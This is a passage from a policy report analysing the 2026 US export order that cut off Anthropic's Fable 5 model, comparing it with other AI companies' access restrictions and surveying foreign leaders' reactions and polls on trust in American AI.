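Axios reported that Anthropic was already keeping out foreign adversaries, so it probably had the tools to block more countries. The R Street Institute objects that users can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and that a location block cannot exclude a foreign engineer in a San Francisco office. The second objection is the larger legal problem, because Lutnick's letter expressly covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to foreign nationals in the United States. But the government's authority is also weakest over this group. If using a model is not a release, blocking every foreign country would have been enough for customers. Anthropic would have had to rely on that argument within hours of receiving the letter,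 and would have risked heavy penalties if it was wrong.

A violation might be more forgivable if the user's location was hidden. Export Law Blog describes a 2009 opinion in which BIS found that Mozilla did not know enough to be liable merely because its servers logged the internet addresses of people downloading its browser in Iran. But Mozilla was giving away a browser and had received no letter warning it about that product, so Anthropic could not safely assume the same leniency.

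Anthropic did not ask for users' nationality at sign-up, R Street notes. It could have asked each user to declare that they were not a foreign person. But BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that a circumstance exists. After collecting millions of declarations, Anthropic would be almost certain that some were false without knowing which ones, and it had no safe harbour for relying on them in good faith. Combining declarations with a location block would have reduced errors, but a foreign intelligence officer could easily lie on the form.

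**American organisations.** A New York bank is not a foreign person, but an Indian engineer who works there may be. The bank would have had to keep such employees off the model, and it could have started with its hiring records, since American employers must check new employees' right to work. This was probably the best option after the first few days, at least for large customers, but it would not have helped individual subscribers. Lutnick's letter of 26 June made this much easier by allowing listed organisations to include their foreign staff. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reads that permission as an explicit response to the risk that an employee's use of the model would count as a deemed export.

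Anthropic could apply for a licence through BIS's online system, citing the letter. But BIS would start from a presumption of denial, and an individual licence is poorly suited to a service with hundreds of millions of users. A licence would have made more sense for a few recipients, such as foreign engineers repairing the safeguards or a friendly government's testers.

Anthropic could have asked BIS in writing whether it might keep serving US citizens inside the United States. BIS would have found it difficult to say no under its own definitions, and a yes would have worked like the comfort letters that governments give banks. The answer might have come too late, since BIS took 90 days to answer the request behind its 2009 cloud opinion and 49 days to answer the one in 2014, while the controls on Fable 5 ended after 18 days. A phone call was faster, and Amodei's exchange with Lutnick left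 little doubt about what the Commerce Secretary wanted, but it did not establish what the law required.

Anthropic did not need to violate the order to challenge it, but it was negotiating with the same officials it would have had to sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, was building Fable 5 into its product and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud.

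Legion also told the court that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed the government, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion had an incentive to say this, because a plaintiff suing the government has to blame the government for its loss. The claim is stronger for Legion's Canadian developers than for any Americans on its staff, because the order did not cover Americans.

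The court never decided any of this. Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after the government lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm, which represented Legion, said the case was about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government can still use the same theory against another lab, which would have no ruling to rely on.

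### Who the order covered

Anthropic cut off all of its customers. How many of them the order covered, and how many the law allowed it to cover, depends on who the users were and where they were located.

| Person | Covered by the letter? | Valid legal power to restrict? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian military intelligence officer in Moscow | Yes, if remote use is an export | Strong on risk, disputed on remote use |
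| French customer in Lyon | Yes, if remote use is an export | Disputed on remote use and on breadth |
| American customer in Paris | Yes, if remote use is an export | Disputed on remote use and on breadth |
| Brazilian customer in Seattle | Yes, if use is a release | Weak |
| Canadian engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights | Yes | Stronger on release, disputed on breadth |
| American customer in Ohio | No | None under the EAR |

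An American user in Paris is an easy case to overlook. She is not a foreign person, but Lutnick also required a licence for exports to "any destination worldwide". A system that checked only passports would have given her access and, on the government's reading, violated the order.

The result for the customer in Lyon depends on whether remote use is an export and whether § 744.22 supports a worldwide rule. If both are true, the government validly restricted her and Anthropic did only what it had to. If remote use is an export but Commerce could restrict only people with a plausible link to the listed countries' military intelligence, the order was overbroad. If remote use is not an export, it is still more sensible to call the order overbroad than to say that Anthropic overcomplied. Read literally, the letter would never have covered her, but on 26 June Commerce exempted named customers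 from the licence requirement, which would have been pointless if customers had never needed a licence. Anthropic could not reasonably have relied on a literal reading that the Commerce Secretary had just contradicted.

Cutting off the user in Ohio is the clear case of overcompliance, but Lutnick's "That's the point" changes how much Anthropic is to blame. The EAR gave him no power to cut off Americans inside the United States, so if he expected a ban on foreign users to take the model down for everyone, he was relying on Anthropic's inability to tell its users apart.

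Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead identify the technical capabilities that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category, 0Y521. Labs would then know in advance which models the government considers dangerous, but not whether a customer's question counts as an export. BIS, Congress or a court would have to decide that separately.

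## Comparison of company access rules with legal requirements

AI companies' other access decisions help show whether the June suspension was an isolated accident or whether companies regularly turn away people the law lets them serve. The law requires some restrictions, and officials ask for others without issuing an order. Companies may also overcomply, or restrict access for reasons such as security and profit.

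### Countries that AI companies leave out

Google lists the places where developers can use its Gemini models through its standard programming interface (API). In June 2026 the list included every UN member except Afghanistan, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Hong Kong and Macau were also missing.

Comprehensive US sanctions, which ban nearly all trade with a country, explain only three of the nine exclusions, those of Cuba, Iran and North Korea. President Trump ended the Syria sanctions programme in mid-2025, though some export restrictions remained. US sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud services but not every use of a chatbot, so they only partly explain its exclusion. All nine countries are under US arms embargoes, but so are Iraq and Lebanon, which Google serves.

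About 1.8 billion people live in the nine countries, and only about 7% of them live in the three under comprehensive sanctions. These figures overstate Google's caution because nearly four fifths of those people live in China. The Chinese government blocks Google's main services and requires public AI services to register, so Google could not reach most of the 1.8 billion regardless of American law.

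Google does not explain why it leaves any country off its list of supported locations for Gemini. It tells developers in unlisted places to try Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. If a company in Belarus can buy the same model through Vertex AI, US law is unlikely to be the reason Belarus is missing from the list.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in China. Some Chinese developers used OpenAI's API anyway, and in June 2024 the company told them it would block their traffic from 9 July. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that eligible customers in China could keep using them. The same US export rules applied to both companies, so those rules alone do not explain OpenAI's block.

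### GitHub's return to Iran

Iran is the clearest case of a country that American companies avoid because the law requires them to. US sanctions forbid supplying "goods, technology, or services" to Iran. In July 2019 the code-sharing service GitHub blocked users there because of these restrictions, according to The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021).

GitHub then asked the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, for a licence. In *Advancing developer freedom* (2021), GitHub announced that it had received one covering "all services for individuals and organizations, private and public, free and paid". Iranian developers had waited about eighteen months. GitHub restored service once it had permission, which suggests that the law, rather than a hidden commercial motive, had caused the block.

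In September 2022 OFAC went further and issued General License D-2, which lets any company provide Iranians with communication services such as messaging, chat and email. GitHub (2022) welcomed it, though its own users already had full access. But *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of Iranian app stores, reports that many other services remained limited because companies applied the licence inconsistently.

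GitHub's licence and the general licence probably had different effects because they covered different companies. GitHub wanted to serve Iran and had spent time and money asking for permission, whereas a general licence also covers companies that never wanted to return. A company loses little revenue by staying out of Iran, because most Iranians cannot pay with Visa or Mastercard and some rely on gift cards or foreign bank accounts. Some of the remaining restrictions are therefore overcompliance, while others are ordinary business decisions that the sanctions make easier to defend.

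Companies also leave restrictions in place after the law changes. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) describes this as a regular occurrence and counts it as overcompliance. Syria may be an example, since it was still missing from Google's list about a year after the sanctions programme ended. Anthropic, by contrast, restored Fable 5 the day after Commerce withdrew the controls. It had far more revenue at stake, because it was regaining customers in every country it serves.

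A restriction can also affect organisations that never chose it. When Google blocked its App Engine hosting service in Iran, Iranians lost access to websites that ran on it, including the free education site Khan Academy. An AI lab that withdraws a model from a country can likewise disable a tutoring app there, even if the app's maker was willing to stay.

### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

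In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places where it does not offer its products. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the rule applies "regardless of where they operate". A games studio in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Chinese company would lose access even if all its staff were Singaporean, but would keep access if the Chinese company owned 40%. A Chinese citizen working for a French company in Paris would also keep access.

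Anthropic said that some Chinese groups were getting around its country restrictions through subsidiaries in other countries. According to The Decoder, it also argued that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could use its models for distillation. The ban covers both customers who buy directly and those who use the models through a cloud platform.

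US law used a similar test for advanced chips, but not for Anthropic's models. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had left the industry unsure whether the requirement still applied.

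Fear of legal penalties is therefore a weak explanation for Anthropic's rule. No official order preceded it, and an Anthropic executive expected it to cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Chief executive Dario Amodei had publicly supported technological sanctions on China, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes. The rule fits his views and also protects the company from competitors that might copy its models.

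This case also shows that a company's motives can be hard to infer from who loses access. Anthropic's rule is based on ownership, a legal category, as restrictions driven by fear of breaking the law tend to be, yet the motive appears to have been security and competition. Anthropic may have chosen ownership because it is easier to check than a customer's intentions, since company registers and annual reports often reveal a majority owner.

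### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

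About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved their participation. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government and was limiting the release "at their request". In Axios' account, officials decided who could use the model, but OpenAI's wording could mean that they only saw its list.

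OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026) but also said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that officials had removed the limits after testing by CAISI, the US government's AI safety institute. About six weeks therefore passed between the first previews and the end of the limits, whereas the president's June order had asked companies for up to 30 days of early access. However, OpenAI's first meetings may have been briefings rather than tests.

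This was an official request, and OpenAI could reasonably have feared an export order if it refused. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had declined officials' request to withdraw a model and had received such an order within hours. If that fear led OpenAI to agree, the limited release meets the definition of overcompliance. But that label would put too much of the responsibility on OpenAI, because the government had asked for exactly this restriction. OpenAI may also have agreed partly because it thought more testing was sensible or wanted to keep officials' goodwill.

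Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 request and the Anthropic order as parts of one shift towards "ad hoc government control". It objects that limiting models just before release does not slow the development of more powerful ones. That is true, but it overlooks that a two-week delay can give officials time to test safeguards and defenders time to fix software before attackers get the model. A better objection is that nobody outside the negotiations knew what OpenAI had to show for the limits to end.

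The request also affected many lawful customers. Lutnick's June order covered foreign persons and foreign destinations, while the GPT-5.6 preview excluded every American company that was not among the 20. The government obtained by request a restriction it could not have imposed under the EAR. The restriction was milder than the June order in one respect, because customers had to wait for a new product but did not lose one their software already used.

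### Data centres and the November 2026 chip rule

BIS took a more formal approach to remote access to chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. BIS issued a rule to stop this in November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

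The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation the chips can do, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

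Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to Chinese companies, which keeps it below the threshold. Renting 100 more to another Chinese company would take it past the threshold, and its suppliers would then need a licence. An owner who refused all Chinese customers from the start, including a company that wanted only 20 chips, would be more cautious than this part of the rule requires.

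The owner might still have reasons to refuse. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across data centres that are linked and share work. An owner with five sites may therefore have to count its Chinese customers across all of them or separate the sites' computers. BIS also made what the law firm calls "contestable" statements about whether earlier rental arrangements had been legal, so owners who had relied on BIS's own opinions about cloud computing may worry about their past business as well as future business.

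Several features of the rule should reduce overcompliance. It has a numerical threshold, and data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), it also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Anthropic had no such threshold, transition period or exemption in June. Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, but buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

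BIS also used the rule to repeal most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights, so AI labs no longer have to worry that officials will suddenly revive an unenforced rule. But the repeal does not stop BIS from sending another lab a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The new rule concerns chips, so it leaves open whether a customer in Lyon who queries a model running in Virginia is receiving an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS narrowed its old position on cloud access without abandoning it.

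Data centre landlords, which rent space and power to companies that own the chips, reacted first. One of their tenants was Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, after a US investigation began but before Commerce had taken any public action. Bridge appears to have gone further than the rules required, although it may have had its own evidence of smuggling, and knowingly helping with an export violation is illegal.

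On 24 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American technology they can buy. DayOne, another landlord, began telling its lenders the same day that it would end its contracts with a Megaspeed unit, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). The Entity List does not itself ban a Malaysian landlord from renting space to these companies, but Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the Malaysian government asked data centres not to host or serve them.

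DayOne also had little to gain by resisting. The tenant used only 18 megawatts of capacity. DayOne hoped to raise billions of dollars from an American stock listing and needed to cut its links to Megaspeed to attract investors. The economic models predict that a company with so little revenue at stake will withdraw quickly, although here the pressure came from investors as much as from possible fines. After Bridge's decision, American banks that had lent to one of its sites tightened their loan terms to guard against possible violations of US law.

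The listing concerned one suspected smuggler, so neither landlord's decision shows that data centres are dropping lawful Chinese customers in general. There are early signs of wider caution, but they are predictions made by two people in the first week of the rule. A property consultant in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data centre industry, told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. A former project manager said that up to half of the capacity already under contract for future use in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Some of the projects at risk would have been too large to serve Chinese customers without a licence, and cancelling those would be what BIS intended.

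### Moonshot's response to China's controls

China's Commerce Ministry proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities. It covers 23 technologies and would require companies to get licenses to deploy some models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through a website or API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

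ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption leaves a gap for new open-weight models, because their weights are not public until the company publishes them.

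The Beijing lab Moonshot AI had such a model ready. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which makes it one of the largest that anyone can download. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November and did so, on the American platform Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It did not wait for the ministry to clarify the rules, as a more cautious company might have.

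This is evidence that AI companies don't automatically overreact to vague export rules. But Moonshot's circumstances were much easier than Anthropic's. Registering an export is less of a burden than withdrawing a product, the ministry had said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and Moonshot had received no letter about its model. Moonshot either complied by registering the release, relied on the open-source provisions without registering, or took a legal risk.

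Moonshot did restrict the model in another way, by removing data about hacking from the training material. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026)). The announcement came about a week after the draft controls, but they could not have motivated the decision unless Moonshot knew about them in advance. A lab has to choose its training data long before a model is finished, and a week is far too short to retrain one of this size.

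### How the cases compare

| Restriction | Best classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Google's API in Cuba, Iran and North Korea | Legally required | Existing licences may permit some uses |
| Google's API in the other six countries | Unclear | Google gives no reasons |
| OpenAI's 2024 block on API use from China | Other reasons | It may have expected stricter rules |
| GitHub in Iran, 2019 to 2021 | Legally required | Some free services may have been lawful |
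| Other companies in Iran after 2022 | Partly cautious beyond the rule | Low revenue may explain many cases |
| Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule | Other reasons | It may have expected stricter rules |
| Anthropic's June 2026 cut to foreign users | Legally required, if the order was valid | No court ruled on the order |
| Anthropic's June 2026 cut to Americans in the US | Cautious beyond the rule | It could not check nationality that night |
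| GPT-5.6 limited release | Officially requested | Fear of an order may have mattered |
| Bridge's removal of Megaspeed | Probably cautious beyond the rule | It may have had evidence of smuggling |
| DayOne's removal of Megaspeed's unit | Officially requested | Its stock market plans also mattered |
| Moonshot's removal of hacking data | Other reasons | It may have known about the draft rules |

Among the AI labs, Anthropic's cut to Americans' access in June 2026 is the only clear case of overcompliance. The other labs' restrictions mostly reflect official requests or the companies' own aims. The June case therefore looks atypical. Its unusual features were an order with no notice period and a nationality test that the company could not apply.

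These cases are a poor sample for estimating how common overcompliance is, because they are the ones that companies announced or journalists noticed. A lab makes no announcement when it rejects a research group in Minsk or never opens an office in a country with complicated rules. The banking data show that such small refusals can add up over years without any dramatic event. Researchers could look for unannounced refusals by applying for accounts from many countries with otherwise identical details, then comparing the rejections with the law in each place.

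Official requests may become more important than overcompliance. The GPT-5.6 request kept more Americans from using a model than any published export rule has, and customers had no order to challenge in court. When one lab agrees to such a request, it becomes harder for its competitors to refuse, as Anthropic did on the afternoon of 12 June.

The chip rule will be a better test of caution because its threshold makes overcompliance easy to recognise. After 17 February, the rule will still allow data centres to rent a few hundred chips to ordinary Chinese companies. If most data centres have dropped these customers too, and other demand was enough to fill only part of the freed capacity, the most likely explanation will be fear of the rule.

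## Statements and polls on legitimacy and foreign trust

The United States needs other countries' help to make export controls work. Foreign governments can stop smuggling, share intelligence about misuse and adopt matching rules, but they have less reason to support a control they consider illegitimate. Foreign customers can also buy from other suppliers.

Legitimacy is partly a matter of opinion, but anyone can check five things about an order:

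- whether the government had the legal authority to issue it;
- whether officials gave reasons and kept to them;
- whether they treated similar companies and users alike;
- whether the people it affected could appeal;
- whether it reached about as far as the danger did.

Lawyers dispute the legal authority for the June order, and no court ruled on it. The order is little better on the other four points.

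Officials gave several reasons for the ban. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. The same day, an official told Axios that the government's own national security systems could be hardened within weeks. Another told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The administration denied any connection with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that "every passing day" proved he had been right to throw the company out of the building. These reasons could all be true, but an official in Ottawa or Tokyo could not have known whether the ban would end with a software fix, better-defended American networks or a political settlement.

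The order also did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Michael Aaron Cody calls hypocrisy in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and an earlier version of Mythos had completed it more often. Officials could reasonably have been stricter with the more capable model, but they published no threshold that other labs could use to judge whether their own models would be restricted.

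Anthropic could apply for licences or sue, but its foreign customers had no obvious procedure of their own and depended on their governments to argue their case. DW reported that The New York Times called the order "unusually expansive" because it could stop Anthropic's own employees in Canada and Britain from using the models.

### Statements by foreign leaders

A person can distrust the US government, trust Anthropic and still think export controls are a sensible safety tool. French President Emmanuel Macron took roughly this position at the G7 summit he hosted in Evian from 15 to 17 June.

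Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of advanced models but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He asked Washington to share its leading models with other democracies and wanted their security agencies to work together directly. He also argued that sharing was in America's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, as Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

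The European Commission also accepted controls in principle. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The order applied the same rule to all foreigners, whether a French hospital or a Russian ministry, so Regnier was in effect asking for friendly countries to be treated differently from hostile ones. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," he said, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, but argued that Europe should be able to use the best ones.

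An exemption for France would have satisfied much of Macron's complaint but little of the French AI and Digital Council's, which was more fundamental. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the council argued that talk of "existential risk", the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival, serves to justify locking down the most advanced models and restricts competition and open-source work. It asked for European computing power that does not mainly serve American companies, European research on leading models, and recruitment of engineers from abroad.

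British Prime Minister Keir Starmer sought an exemption. Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, wrote that the most advanced model in the world had been "switched off by a foreign government", and called for Britain to develop its own. He added that British hospitals had been piloting the model. It had been public for only three days, so any pilots must have been limited. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney was milder, saying "Nobody has done anything wrong", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, but that Canadians would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify".

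These statements are weak evidence that the order changed anyone's mind, since the shutdown was a useful example for people who already wanted less dependence on the United States. Before Lutnick's letter, the Commission had proposed a package of laws on technological sovereignty earlier in June, and Canada had published a national AI strategy with similar aims, as Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Politicians as far apart as France's Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders joined the calls for European AI, according to Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*.

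DW reported that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called at the summit for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should help design controls so that they all apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". He objected to how Washington had made its decision, not to controls as such.

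ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports that Brazil, Kenya and South Korea attended the summit as guests. But neither AP's nor Reuters' coverage of the AI talks quotes a Brazilian or Kenyan official on the order, so the known reactions come mostly from rich countries and India. African and Latin American governments may have cared less about losing such a new and expensive model, or reporters may not have asked them.

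### Trusted partners and exemptions

Several G7 delegations proposed to Lutnick at the summit's opening dinner that a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, be exempt from the ban, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

Britain had already been lobbying for its own exemption. A source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide (Koopman, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, 2026). An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical" (*Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models*, reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026).

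The official had a point, because if a flaw in the safeguards lets any user unlock the model's hacking abilities, a Russian spy can exploit it through a British account as easily as through a Brazilian one. This is a good argument against exempting a whole country, but a weaker one against exempting selected organisations that control who uses their accounts. Commerce accepted that distinction ten days later, when it restored Mythos 5 to US firms that the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) described as "trusted". Foreign staff at the listed firms could then use the model, but engineers at a British bank could not. The danger alone does not explain this difference, although the US government can inspect and punish an American bank more easily than a British one.

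The choice between exempting countries and exempting companies would also affect overcompliance. If Washington exempted Britain, Canada and Japan, a lab would have to tell a British user from an Irish one, which is harder than telling Americans from foreigners. The lab would then have more reason to shut everyone out. A list of companies would avoid this problem, but it would leave out individuals and most small firms, and every government would lobby to get its own companies onto it.

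The summit produced no such scheme. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how advanced models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Allied users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, at the same time as everyone else. The lobbying for special treatment therefore had no visible result, though it may have added to the pressure on Lutnick to lift the controls altogether.

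Access to Mythos remained a separate problem. On 1 July the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for it, but had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. European officials were also in Washington to plan regular talks on technology, including advanced AI models. The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on supply chains for AI and critical minerals, so they evidently still trusted Washington enough to sign agreements with it.

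### Polls and buyer surveys

No published poll appears to have used the same question with people outside the United States before and after the order, so existing surveys cannot show how much the order reduced trust.

Polls show that trust in the US government was already low before Lutnick's letter. In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. By the following spring, people in many countries viewed China more favourably than the United States, as Pew reported in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026). A bad poll result for the United States in July would therefore be weak evidence about the letter's effect.

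Only 19% of non-Americans polled by the consultancy Public First said they distrusted American models, and most of that 19% used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models and then American ones. Laughlin (2026) found in *AI Trust Report 2026* that trust in AI was stable or rising in most countries outside the English-speaking world.

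Two surveys of businesses came after the order. European Cloud (2026) reported that most German firms told the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, that they depended on American digital technology but did not see this as an urgent risk, and that many had no plans to reduce their dependence. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) found that 64% of decision makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees expected to spend more with their current AI suppliers over the next year. Their main criteria for choosing a supplier were accuracy, security and compliance. Neither result suggests a collapse of confidence, but firms may worry more than they did in May and still see no practical alternative.

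| Survey | When | Whom it asked | Main limit as a test of the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, trust in regulators | 2025 | 28,333 adults outside the US | A year too early |
| Laughlin | Up to 30 April 2026 | 700 to 5,000 people a month per brand in each country | Stops before the order |
| Pew Research Center, views of the US and China | 8 February to 13 May 2026 | Adults in three dozen countries | Stops before the order |
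| Public First | Published in mid-June 2026 | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries | Probably finished before the order |
| Pew Research Center (2026), global AI development | 22 to 28 June 2026 | US adults | No foreigners |
| ifo Institute | July 2026 | 5,600 German firms | No matching survey from before June |
| Morning Consult | 21 to 24 July 2026 | 2,000 business decision makers | Spending plans, not trust |

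Poll answers about trust in American technology are evidently a poor guide to what people will buy. Almost two thirds of people in five EU countries told YouGov that European alternatives to services like Google's and Amazon's were a good idea, and only 13% called them a bad one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Almost two thirds of Europeans back replacing US tech, poll finds*. Fewer thought the change was practical. In Sweden, 94% wanted the EU to prioritize investment in European-controlled digital infrastructure, yet around 80% of Europe's digital technology still comes from outside the EU, according to Trindade Pereira (2026).

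Industry surveys need even more caution. Civo, a London cloud company, reported that 90% of British IT leaders wanted more support for British technology (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*), which Civo itself sells.

Laughlin's data are probably the best for testing this, because Morning Consult runs the survey continuously. It asks people in more than 40 countries whether they trust a company to "do the right thing", with answers from "a lot" to "not at all". Researchers could compare Germans' answers about Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral in May and August. If trust fell for both American companies but not for Mistral, the order probably hurt trust in American AI in general. If it fell only for Anthropic, people may have blamed the company for the shutdown, although other news about the company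 that summer could also explain the drop.

Professional advisers reacted faster than the public. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, the research firm Gartner told clients that a government had for the first time blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and that it would probably happen again. Buyers who follow such advice may keep using American models while arranging a backup, which would be a loss of trust that a survey of spending would miss.

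### The defence of the order

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for the government's relationship with the labs. In October he defended export controls as a way to make labs cooperate. Stan reports that he pointed to earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of certain technologies, and said the government had many other tools, including the Justice Department. He said labs should expect the president "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

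His case is stronger than many critics acknowledge. The June executive order had made testing before release voluntary, and a voluntary system achieves little if a lab can ignore officials without consequence. AI companies often say their products could be dangerous and ask governments to regulate them. Michael is sceptical of companies that ask the government to stop them, but anyone who takes their warnings seriously should want a government that can halt a release.

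The halt was also reversible, unlike an attack or the theft of a capability. The speed that alarmed foreign critics probably reduced the damage. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that the suspension probably did little harm to large companies, because few had built anything important on a model released three days earlier. An order in September would have broken far more products.

Encryption is an awkward precedent for Michael, however, because Cody uses the same history to argue that software controls fail. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption software. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder controls, because it could not contain published mathematics. But Cody's argument applies better to open-weight models than to a hosted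 model like Fable 5, which its developer can control at least until someone steals or copies it. Anthropic switched off the servers running Fable 5 within hours.

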